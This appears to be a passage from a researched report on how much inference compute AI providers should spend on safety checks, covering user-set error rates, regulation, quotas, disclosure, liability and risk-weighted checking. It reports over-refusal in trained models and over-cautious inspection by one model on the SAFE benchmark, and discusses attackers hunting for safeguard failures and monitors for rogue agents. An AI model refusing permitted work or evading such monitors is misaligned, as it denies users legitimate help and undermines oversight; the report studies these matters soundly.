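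Vetting also leaves the decision with the provider. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. Anthropic takes a security team's context into account when it grants Defense Access, but the team does not get the final say that Bianco wants.

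### Choosing an error rate instead of a budget

Even a user with full control would struggle to say how many tokens a safety check should use, but would find it easier to say how often the check may fail. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to ordinary wrong answers. The user sets a tolerated error rate, ε, and the method works out when the model should stop reasoning.

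As the model reasons, the method repeatedly measures how confident the model is in its current answer. If confidence rises above an upper threshold, the model stops and gives its answer. If confidence falls below a lower threshold, the method stops the model and gives up on the question. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, so the model has to keep growing more confident to continue.

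Each threshold can cause its own kind of error. The upper one may stop the model when it is confident and wrong. Over a set of questions, the error rate is the average of

[confidence has reached the upper threshold] × [the answer is wrong]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The lower threshold may stop a model that would have found the right answer later. That error counts for more if the model would have held the right answer through most of its remaining steps. Users can set a separate tolerance for each kind.

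To choose the thresholds, the method tries many candidates on a validation set, a collection of questions with known answers. A candidate qualifies if

measured error + correction ≤ ε

The correction accounts for chance and is larger when the validation set is smaller. Among the qualifying candidates, the method selects the one that wastes the fewest reasoning steps. The method guarantees that the true error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure chosen in advance.

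Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They set the thresholds on 50 problems, measured the errors on the rest, and repeated this with 40 random splits. With the correction, errors on the unseen problems stayed below the target, but many runs without it exceeded the target. The correction also worked when they set the thresholds on mathematics questions and tested them on science questions, or the reverse. The method worked less well when the problems used to set the thresholds needed much less reasoning than the test problems, particularly with the lower threshold.

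The method also shows where extra reasoning is wasted. When at least half of the questions were too hard for the model, many runs in a system with only an upper threshold used their whole budget because the model never became confident. Adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens.

Instead of wrong answers, a safety version would have to count harmful requests that the model helped with and harmless ones that it refused, probably with a tolerance for each. Safety labels depend on a policy and the people who apply it, rather than on an answer key like the ones for competition problems. The loss would also have to reflect severity, or an insult would count the same as a working recipe for a nerve agent.

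The stopping signal would have to change too. A model can be very confident in the correct steps of a dangerous procedure, so its confidence in an answer does not show whether the answer is safe to give. Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and science, mainly because existing signals do not work for tasks with less structured answers. Their guarantee also assumes that errors change steadily in one direction as a threshold moves. This assumption would fail for safety if longer reasoning sometimes made a model less safe, a possibility that researchers have measured directly.

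Rare harms would demand far more data. Suppose a user wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below ε, and the model makes no errors on n validation examples. If the true rate were ε, a clean run of that length would have probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so n has to be large enough that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

A tolerance of 5% requires 59 examples, but a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000, all labelled and without a single failure. Few users could assemble such a set, though a provider might.

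The assumption that future requests will resemble the validation set is the hardest thing to change. It is reasonable for mathematics problems, which do not change in response to the threshold. But people trying to get past a safeguard look for requests on which it fails, and a guarantee about average requests does not cover those requests.

### Other people, defaults and attackers

Users who tolerate more wrong answers mostly bear the consequences themselves, but safety errors may harm other people. If a business runs an email agent with few checks and the agent sends customers' records to the wrong person, the business saves compute and its customers suffer from the leak. Economists have a formal argument about such harms to third parties, which belongs to the case for regulation. It means the argument from risk tolerance applies only to risks the user bears.

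"The user" is also often several people, and those with the most at stake may have no control over these settings. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, an administrator on an Enterprise plan can remove effort levels from the menu or choose the default for new chats. A developer who builds a game on Gemini chooses the filters for everyone who plays it.

Many users who do have a setting will probably leave it alone. The Claude app marks one level as the default, and Anthropic tells people that the defaults work well for everyday tasks. There seem to be no public figures on how many users change them. When users keep the default, the company that chose it has in effect set the split. Google's choice matters particularly because Gemini's adjustable filters are off unless a developer turns them on. Google leaves them off because it considers the model's ordinary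 behaviour safe enough for most uses.

People who mean harm have a reason to turn the checks down, which is a serious problem for external classifiers, whose main purpose is to stop them. Defenders of user control reply that criminals already have what they need. Bianco points out that attackers can choose an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, or one whose safety training somebody has removed, and argues that such models have closed most of the gap in reasoning.

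This reply is fair for routine attacks but weaker for attacks that need the most capable models. According to Pogorelec, an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Attackers would value those bugs as much as defenders do. Letting every user set the level of safety checks on the most capable models would therefore help attackers find bugs that they could not easily find with other models, and vetting users looks like the better way to help defenders.

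### A dial that only goes up

An obvious compromise is to let users raise safety spending but not lower it past a floor. Each request would then get

max(floor, user's choice)

A hospital could pay for more checks on an agent that handles patient records, but a careless or malicious user could not switch off the basic ones. Users who never open a settings menu would still get those basic checks.

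Some products already let customers add safety checks to a minimum set by the provider. Gemini's protections against the worst harms are always on and its other filters are off by default, so developers can only add to the default protection. A customer who runs gpt-oss-safeguard on top of a hosted model likewise adds to the provider's own checks. Minimum effort levels are different because they reserve no compute for safety.

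Under the compromise, low-risk users lose the savings they would make by spending less on safety checks. If a business spends $10,000 a month on having a model translate furniture catalogues, and the provider passes on the cost of the checks, a floor of 20% safety overhead would add $2,000 to the bill, although hardly any of the requests could hurt anyone. A floor of 1%, about what Anthropic's newest published classifiers need, would add $100, and few users would object. The case for letting users go below the floor therefore depends a good deal on how expensive the checks are.

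A dial that only adds checks also does little for Bianco's security teams, who want fewer refusals. They would still need vetted access or an open model. If a cautious business turned its filters up, its own customers could also start getting refusals they had no way to change.

Someone other than the user would also have to choose the floor. If the provider chooses it, the provider can lower it again whenever competition or cost makes that attractive.

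## The case for a rule set by regulators

If a law set the minimum compute for safety checks, a provider could not lower it when the checks became expensive. The economic arguments for such a law are that the people who decide how much to spend on safety often do not suffer when something goes wrong, and that a provider that spends more than its rivals is at a competitive disadvantage.

### Harm that falls on other people

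Economists call a cost that falls on third parties, such as the customers whose records an email agent leaks, an externality. A short derivation shows how it lowers safety spending. Let s be safety spending on one request (not the safety share, which had the same letter earlier), c the cost of each unit of s, and H the harm if something goes wrong. Suppose the probability of harm falls as spending rises:

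p(s) = p0·exp(−ks)

Here p0 is the probability with no checks, and k sets how quickly spending reduces it. Each extra unit removes the same proportion of the risk that is left. The cost of a request to everybody, checks and expected harm together, is

c·s + p0·exp(−ks)·H

This total is lowest where the last unit of spending prevents exactly as much harm as it costs:

k·p0·exp(−ks)·H = c

Solving for s gives society's best amount:

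s* = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·H/c)

A chooser who bears only a fraction b of the harm weighs b·H where society weighs H. The same steps then give

s = (1/k)·ln(b·k·p0·H/c) = s* − ln(1/b)/k

So the chooser spends ln(1/b)/k too little, or nothing at all if the formula gives a negative number.

As an invented example, suppose s is measured in cents, so that c = $0.01, and k = 0.5, p0 = 0.0001 and H = $10,000. Without checks, one request in 10,000 does $10,000 of damage, an expected harm of $1 per request. Each cent spent on checks removes about 39% of the remaining risk.

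| Fraction of harm the chooser bears | Safety spending | Expected harm left | Total cost to everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (society's best) | 7.8 cents | 2 cents | 9.8 cents |
| b = 0.1 | 3.2 cents | 20 cents | 23.2 cents |
| b = 0.02 | Nothing | 100 cents | 100 cents |

The chooser who bears a tenth of the harm still spends about 40% of the best amount, but leaves ten times as much harm.

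The shortfall gets smaller as checks improve. If each cent bought ten times as much risk reduction (k = 5), the best amount for society would be 1.2 cents. The chooser with b = 0.1 would spend 0.8 cents, and even the one with b = 0.02 would spend about half a cent. The steep fall in the cost of Anthropic's classifiers therefore weakens this argument for a rule on the risks those classifiers cover.

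This argument depends on p(s) falling as spending rises. If extra checking did nothing, the best amount for everyone would be zero, and a floor would waste money. If longer reasoning made a model less safe, a floor on reasoning would do harm.

A regulator would also have to estimate k, p0 and H, and could get them wrong. Because H and b enter the formula in the same way, a regulator who underestimates the harm tenfold would set spending at 3.2 cents, the same amount as a chooser who bears a tenth of the harm. The derivation shows that a selfish chooser spends too little, but it doesn't establish that a regulator would get closer to the right amount.

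### Competition between providers

The second argument applies even to a provider that cares about other people. Suppose two providers each spend 3.2 cents per request on safety checks and would both like to spend 7.8. If only one raises its spending, it pays 4.6 cents more per request than its rival, or $46,000 a day on a million requests, and has to raise its prices or accept lower profits. Each might be happy to spend more if the other did too, but neither wants to go first. A legal minimum removes that problem because it raises both providers' costs at once.

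Strict checks can also drive customers away by causing refusals, as when Hugging Face and the engineer at ./techtipsy switched to open-weight models. A provider that loses customers to refusals has a reason to loosen its safeguards, whatever they cost to run.

Economists and game theorists have studied such races for a decade. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists several models of why developers may neglect safety, including one from 2023 in which racing developers divide the compute they buy between safety and performance. These models show that developers can underspend on safety. There is little evidence that they have underspent on checks of running AI models, and some evidence that they have not. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August without any law requiring it, and stopped part of its training while Anthropic continued. Customer pressure may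 also have helped remove needless blocks from Anthropic's safeguards.

This argument, too, is weaker when checks use little compute, because they then hardly affect a provider's prices or profits. A required minimum also constrains only the providers it covers. If it makes hosted models more expensive or more restrictive, some customers will move to open-weight models that they can run without external checks.

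### What the law requires in December 2026

No law in the European Union, California or New York sets a minimum amount of compute for safety checks on a running model. Published summaries of the three main bills before the US Congress don't mention one either.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to an indirect duty. Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have to evaluate and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, as Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The accompanying code of practice, still a draft when Caputo described it, calls for a written framework that sets out the risks and how providers will deal with them. A provider could meet these duties partly by running classifiers on every request, but it would decide how much compute the classifiers get.

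These rules use compute only to decide which models they cover. The EU presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared this threshold with the 10²⁶ in a since-revoked US executive order and with Britain's emerging voluntary code. None of the three imposes any obligation on inference.

A law on safety checks might need a trigger other than training compute. Ansari gives the example of an ability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The second model could be just as dangerous and still fall well below the EU's threshold.

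California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. Both let the company choose its safeguards, so a developer could describe its run-time checks in detail or hardly at all.

The FRONTIER Act began in Congress in July as a bipartisan bill that would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and model cards (documents that describe a model), with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised version as the least prescriptive of three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval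 before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them, and would require models to meet government standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), its sponsor Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". She means that states could pass stricter laws, not that companies would be required to use a minimum amount of compute.

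Two parts of the SAFE AI Act could still affect how companies use compute. Government standards might end up requiring checks at run time. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, make companies follow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, but this power covers building models, not checking them in use. Hashim and colleagues say most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

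### Quotas for safety research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has come closest to proposing a quota. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that the US government could require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The main purpose is to slow the development of dangerous AI without leaving chips idle.

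Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the shares of compute. Companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the safety quota, with limited exceptions, so a company that used the quota to improve its models would be funding improvements its competitors could also use. Auditors would then not have to judge whether each project was really safety research, which the AI Futures Project thinks would be very hard because most research improves both safety and capability.

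The paper acknowledges that companies may keep their best code out of research they have to publish, which would make the research less useful. It therefore proposes starting the quota at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raising it to something like 25% once the rules work.

Other proposals for a fixed share also barely address the compute used to run models. Gan recounts that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had then secured to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years, and that Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks for a quarter of compute to go to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests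 of ability (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169). The 25% is the midpoint of the 20–30% of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety. Ptd offers it as an example that could set a precedent, but a reactor's cost structure seems a poor guide to dividing compute.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether the compute for more safety research should come from serving customers or from the research that makes models more capable. In Gan's model, a single lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. It takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, and there is a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during that time. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example and treats them as assumptions, not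 estimates.

A regulator then tries to make the catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no new capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers all later risk, and half of that learning would happen without dedicated compute. The speed of learning, relative to the start, is

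½ + ½·√(safety share / 5%)

Customers also get diminishing returns from compute. If their share falls from 45% to i, and capability research continues as before, they lose a fraction of their services equal to

1 − √(i / 45%)

Setting this to 11.5% gives i = 35.2%, which leaves 14.8% for safety. Nearly tripling the safety compute therefore makes learning about 36% faster.

The compute could come from capability research instead. At this allocation, that would remove 25% more risk for the same amount of compute, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time. It would also delay the point when the lab finishes that research and can give its compute to customers. Customers lose less from this delay than from giving up some compute now, unless they would end up with more than 63.5% of all compute once the research is finished.

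In the model, taking compute from customers for extra safety work, and doing most of that work early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from a starting risk of 25% to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

Gan concludes that the compute for safety checks should come from customers, but Gan's own check against real accounts suggests it should come from capability research. One frontier lab spent at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than paying customers in 2026. In the model, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers once research uses more than 64% of the total, even if customers could use all the compute freed from research. Gan's conclusion therefore depends on a starting split between research and customers that may not match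 the industry.

The model also assumes that the lab has no aims of its own and that the regulator can see and enforce every share. It represents competitors with a fixed deadline. The model can therefore help a regulator decide where to find the compute for a quota, but it cannot show whether the quota would still work if labs competed or tried to evade it.

Neither proposal transfers easily to checks on a running model. Gan's lab does safety research early because the knowledge it produces can protect every later model, but checks can't be done early because each one protects only the request it inspects. Publishing everything also works badly for checks, since attackers could more easily get around a published classifier. And a company could meet the 25% research quota without running any classifiers.

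### Shares, results, disclosure and liability

Requiring a model to spend a set share of its inference compute on safety checks is only one way for a regulator to act. The alternatives differ in what someone has to measure and in what happens when checks come to need less compute.

| Rule | What the law sets | What somebody has to measure | Who benefits when checks get cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
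| Required share | Safety compute as a proportion of the total | Safety compute and task compute | Nobody, until the share changes |
| Required result | The risk or harm that may remain | Risk or harm | The provider |
| Disclosure duty | What companies must publish | Compute by category | The provider |
| Liability | Who pays for harm | The harm and its cause, case by case | The provider |

Regulators can measure whether a company spends a required share of its inference compute on safety checks. The requirement also applies to all companies equally, and the AI Futures Project points out that this makes it harder for a government to single out a company it dislikes. But it ties safety spending to the size of a task rather than its danger. With a 20% overhead, a harmless coding job that costs $5 to run would get $1 of checks, while a two-cent question about a pathogen would get less than half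 a cent.

In the invented example, the regulator could cap the expected harm at 2 cents per request instead of fixing how much providers spend on checks. If checks became ten times as effective, a provider could meet the cap by spending 0.8 cents, but under a fixed spending rule it would still have to spend 7.8. The cap would need revising too, because the best level of expected harm for society would then be only 0.2 cents. But the total cost to society, including both harm and spending, would be 2.8 cents per request under the outdated cap, compared with 7.8 under the outdated spending rule.

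In the long run, the AI Futures Project prefers a rule that requires a result: each company would have to keep its risk below a limit, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate that risk. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Such a limit would give companies a reason to pay for expensive run-time safeguards, including AI monitors that watch for rogue agents, whenever these lowered their risk.

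The weak point of a risk limit is that assessors would have to estimate the risk of existential catastrophe by judgment, since they can't calculate it from past cases. Companies would press assessors to judge the systems safe. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with simpler rules and moving to a risk limit as assessors gain experience. Common, minor harms are easier to measure, so for those, requiring a result looks better from the start than requiring a share of compute.

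Requiring disclosure would be less demanding for everyone. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a detailed plan in which each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The report would include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Companies would at first include it in their SB 53 frameworks, and later in something with tougher penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures.

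This proposal also aims to slow AI development. In a shorter version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. But the reports would also cover checks on running models, because safeguard classifiers have their own category. In the illustrative report, classifiers take 4% of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19%, an overhead of about a fifth if the classifiers check only customers' requests. Each entry for a monitoring job would also point to the work being monitored. With real figures of this kind, outsiders could finally compare providers, though the compute spent on safety deliberation within a model's own reasoning would still not be separated from the total for serving customers.

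Disclosure could ease the competition problem without forcing any company to spend more compute on safety checks, since a company that wanted to raise its spending could see whether its rivals had done the same. Some of the oversight this requires may be in place soon. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

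Liability raises b, the fraction of the harm borne by whoever chooses how much compute to spend on checks. If companies always paid for the damage their systems did, b would be 1 and they would choose the amount that is best for society, using their own knowledge of what checks can do. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A Senate draft reported in September would instead impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

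In practice b would stay below 1. Suppose victims can prove what caused the harm in half of all cases, and the company can pay only 40% of the damage before it runs out of money. Then b is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and in the invented example the company spends 4.6 cents where society would want 7.8. The gap is widest for the largest harms, which no company could pay for. Courts also act only after the harm has happened, which is too late if it is irreversible. Liability therefore works much better for the leaked customer records than for a catastrophe.

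### Does a fixed share reward waste?

The usual objection to a required share is that it measures how much compute a company uses on safety checks, not how well the checks work. If an engineer found a way to run the same checks with a tenth of the compute, the company would save nothing, because it would still have to use the rest of its quota. Anthropic would have had much less reason to develop its probes under such a law.

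Defenders of a required share of compute can reply that a company which has to spend the money will want useful checks in return. Good checks prevent scandals and lawsuits, and under a quota they cost no more than bad ones. If an engineer made a check more efficient, that would also free compute for checks on other risks, such as those from agents that providers now monitor only in part.

This reply doesn't account for refusals. A useful check sometimes blocks a paying customer, so a company under competitive pressure might well prefer a useless one that uses up the quota without annoying anyone. To prevent that, the regulator would have to test whether the checks catch anything, which would mean measuring results.

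A better reply is that a required minimum share of compute can serve as a backstop where results are hard to measure. The regulator could set the minimum low, review it often and exempt any provider that proved its system safe enough with less. Providers would then still have a reason to make their checks more efficient, and a badly chosen minimum would do less damage. For rare and severe harms, though, where the case for a minimum is strongest, few providers could prove enough to earn the exemption.

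## The case for spending according to the stakes of each action

A model that spends a fixed share of its inference compute on safety checks will check a request for a furniture catalogue more than it needs to and a question about a pathogen too little. Some people conclude that no single share is right, whoever sets it. Most of what an AI agent does can be undone or hardly matters, so they would check most actions lightly and spend much more compute on the few that could do lasting damage.

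The best public figure for how few agent actions are irreversible comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that agents had made through its API and used Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, Claude classified each call separately, so the figure doesn't account for the combined effect of a series of calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and Anthropic expects agents to do riskier work as they spread to other fields.

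### A hundredfold cost for one action in a thousand

Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, uses this imbalance to answer the claim that competition makes expensive safety measures unaffordable. That claim assumes a company applies the measure to everything it runs. Suppose it applies the measure to only a fraction q of its actions, and each of those then costs M times as much as usual. The company's total cost rises by

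q × (M − 1)

Spending 100 times as much (M = 100) on 0.1% of actions (q = 0.1%) raises total spending by 9.9%, which Gooen rounds to 10%. That is about half the overhead OpenAI reports for its monitoring. The extra money could pay for heavy monitoring of those actions, or for a different model that is easier to understand or has been tested more.

The result is sensitive to q. Gooen also writes of reserving such treatment for "<1%" of tasks, and at 1%, hundredfold treatment would nearly double the company's costs. Applying it to every irreversible call in Anthropic's sample would add 79% to costs, though tenfold treatment of those calls would add only 7%. Strictly, q should be the share of compute that the treated actions would otherwise use, rather than their share of all actions. If the dangerous tasks are ten times as long as the average one, 0.1% of actions use about 1% of the compute,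 and hundredfold treatment again nearly doubles costs.

### What happens when the selector misses

Something has to pick out the dangerous actions, and the argument depends on how well this selector works. Take a million actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous, all equally so. Suppose the expensive treatment prevents 99% of the harm from any action that gets it. If the selector misses a fraction m of the dangerous actions, the share of harm left is

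m + (1 − m) × 1%

A selector that misses a tenth of the actions that need treatment leaves 10.9% of the risk, about eleven times the 1% that a perfect selector leaves. Even a flawless treatment would only reduce that to 10%, while halving the misses would reduce it to about 6%.

False alarms affect the cost in the same way that misses affect the harm:

| Selector | Actions treated | Added cost | Harm left |
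|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1,000 | 9.9% | 1% |
| Misses a tenth, no false alarms | 900 | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| Misses a tenth, flags 1% of harmless actions | 10,890 | 108% | 10.9% |

To catch 900 of the dangerous actions and keep the added compute near 10%, the selector can flag only about 100 of the 999,000 harmless ones, or one in 10,000. Anthropic's staged classifiers show that selection can work, but their first stage passes on about 5.5% of traffic. That rate is practical only because the second stage uses far less than a hundred times the usual compute.

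A rule based on stakes would work better if combined with a light check on every action, which would reduce the harm from actions the selector misses. If the light check added 1% to costs and stopped half of that harm, about 6% of the total harm would remain, and the total added cost would still be about 10%.

Gooen suggests two ways to find the critical tasks. One is to get better at recognising them, and Gooen expects some to be obvious, such as developing frontier models or migrating a large company's database. The other is to sell a more reliable agent at a hundred times the price, which Gooen expects customers would buy for some of their most important work. That is plausible when a mistake would hurt the customer, but customers have little reason to pay so much to protect others.

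Gooen also suggests arranging the work so that the dangerous part takes little computation. Companies already do this when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send a request. This looks more dependable than trying to recognize dangerous actions as they come up. If only one heavily checked agent has the password to the production database, which holds customers' data, a selector doesn't have to notice when another agent tries to change it.

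One reader of *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked how the top few per cent of tasks were to be ranked, and noted that providers already run classifiers on every prompt. The reply was that those classifiers mainly refuse openly dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb, whereas the post concerns legitimate work in which a mistake could have serious consequences. Gooen accepts that risk may be spread too widely across tasks for the spending to be concentrated, but doesn't expect this.

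### Matching the check to the action

A check is worth running when the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs:

(1 − g) × p × c > cost of the check

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the harm if it is, and g is the fraction of errors the check misses. A web search and a bank transfer may be equally likely to be wrong, but only the transfer deserves much scrutiny.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this kind in a simulation. Each task had 20 actions, of which on average 58% only read information, 28% made reversible changes and 14% made irreversible ones. A controller could let an action run, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage) or ask a human to approve it. It chose the option with the lowest total of expected harm, compute and human time.

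When the controller prioritized the actions most likely to be wrong, 14.75% of tasks had a harmful side effect. When it also considered consequences, the rate was 7.02% with the same compute. Verifying every action took about twice the compute, and the rate was still 15.47% because Zhang and colleagues assumed that verification misses 42% of errors. Most of the gain came from having stronger checks for the actions that needed them. When the controller considered consequences but could only verify actions, the rate rose to 15.53%.

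A simpler rule ranked actions by p × c and gave the top ones the strongest check available. It did slightly better, at 5.82%, but sent 45% more actions to a human. Zhang and colleagues assumed that human approval stops 96% of errors, which may be too high for a reviewer with a long queue. They present the results as a ranking of rules under their assumptions, not as evidence about deployed agents.

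Tests outside this simulation support the same conclusion. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which studies agents that rely on stored notes, reports that fitting verification to the action reduced the resources it used by 34% to 59% across three models, without letting any harmful action through. In simulated control tasks without language models, *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) found that extra search worked at least as well when triggered by predicted risk as when run at regular intervals. However, more thinking can be the wrong response to danger. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested eight models on real-time navigation and found that raising the effort level above medium slowed every model and worsened its safety score.

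### Training a model to make the choice

The model itself can also be the selector. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, developed TARS, a method that trains a model to reason longer about requests whose safety is hard to judge. They started with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model that answers without reasoning first, and trained it on about 3,600 examples of reasoning about harmful requests, written by DeepSeek-R1. They kept this stage short because a lightly trained model tries more varied approaches in the next stage, reinforcement learning.

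That stage used 2,000 prompts, a mix of harmful requests, ordinary harmless ones and ambiguous ones that sound harmful but are not. Each attempt earned

f × s for a harmful prompt, or

f × h for a harmless or ambiguous prompt

The factor f is 1 if the model marks off its reasoning correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A moderation tool scores the answer between 0 and 1 on several kinds of harm, and s is 1 minus the highest score, or 1 if every score is below 0.1. The factor h is another model's rating of how well the answer does what the user asked. An answer to a harmful request whose worst score is 0.3 therefore earns 0.7, however long the model reasoned.

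Training on a mix of prompts keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the model learned to refuse even harmless requests, and its responses became much shorter. Refusing a harmless request earns little under h, so a model trained on all three kinds of prompt has to distinguish between them.

Kim and colleagues then attacked the model in four ways, using 400 harmful requests, and separately tested whether it would answer harmless questions that look dangerous. At a given level of resistance to attack, the model trained with TARS refused fewer harmless questions than models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, trained on ranked pairs of answers, or trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning. It also struck a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions than some open models more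 than five times its size. Whoever chooses the mix of training prompts still decides how cautious the model will be, because a larger proportion of harmful prompts made it safer but also more likely to refuse, and shortened its reasoning.

The model varied the length of its reasoning by topic. It wrote an average of 290 tokens about requests for hate speech, 306 about help with crimes, 372 about potentially inappropriate topics and 457 about advice it might not be qualified to give. The length tracked the ambiguity of the request more than the stakes. The model wrote a third less about help with crimes than about advice it might not be qualified to give, even though helping with a crime could do more damage than giving poor advice.

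Short reasoning makes sense when a request is plainly harmful and the model only has to refuse. But the model learns from the reward that some mistakes are worse than others only to the extent that the moderation scores reflect it. Some of the extra reasoning about advice probably went into composing the answers, which were more than three times as long as those about hate speech. The trained model's internal state also differed between attacks and ambiguous questions before it had written any reasoning, which fits other evidence that models make safety decisions early.

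### Do models pay for safety information?

TARS shows that training can change how long a model thinks about a request. Agents also have to decide whether to look for information they don't have. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called SAFE. In each scenario, a model plays a professional who must decide whether to launch an AI system, such as an emergency triage assistant in a hospital. The model can inspect safety evidence first or launch at once.

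A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and halting earns 0. The 900 scenarios combine five fields of work, three probabilities of a problem (10%, 40% and 70%), four levels of severity, five penalties for inspection and three ways of presenting the evidence. Four of the penalties are 0, 10, 30 and 60 points. Under the fifth, called Extreme, asking for the evidence may instead trigger a review that cancels the project. Tafveez ran GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each scenario.

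The payoffs imply a break-even point. Let p be the chance of a problem, and assume that any problem would make the launch fail and that inspection would always reveal it. A model that skips gets, on average,

100(1 − p) − 150p

A model that inspects at a cost of k launches if it finds nothing and halts if it finds a problem, so it gets

100(1 − p) − k

Subtracting one from the other leaves 150p − k. Inspection therefore pays whenever its cost is below 150p.

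| Chance of a problem | Average if the model skips | Average if it inspects, before the cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 90 | 15 |
| 40% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 70% | −75 | 30 | 105 |

At 10%, then, a model should pay 10 points but not 30. At 70% it should pay any of the listed prices.

The models behaved quite differently. All the figures below are inspection rates, and those in the last column come from a separate test of 50 selected scenarios.

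| Model | Overall | Chance of a problem from 10% to 70% | Severity from negligible to high | Cost from 0 to 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | Near 100% throughout | 85% to near 100% | 100% to 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 60% to 81% | 51% to 98% | 100% to 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 60% to 74% | 39% to near 100% | 100% to 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 40% to 53% | 15% to 89% | 100% to 18% |

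The models responded strongly to severity and cost, but a sevenfold rise in the chance of a problem moved none of them by more than 21 points. The break-even rule overstates this apparent failure to weigh probability. A "negligible" problem in SAFE is a labelling error in the documentation that affects nobody, and Tafveez counts launching anyway as the right response. Inspection can't improve that decision, so it has no value however likely the problem is. Much the same is true of "low" severity problems, for which a patch after launch is enough.

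If inspection matters only for the two higher levels of severity, a model that followed the rule would inspect severe problems at two of the four listed point deductions when the chance of a problem is 10%, and at all four when it is 70%. Its inspection rate would rise by 50 percentage points on the severe problems and by 25 on average over all four levels. Sonnet's rate rose by 21, which is close to that average. GPT-5.5 and o3 rose by 14 and 13, about half as much as they should have. Opus, the most cautious of the four, hardly changed because it inspected nearly everything regardless of the stakes. It must often have given up 60 points for information worth 15 at most.

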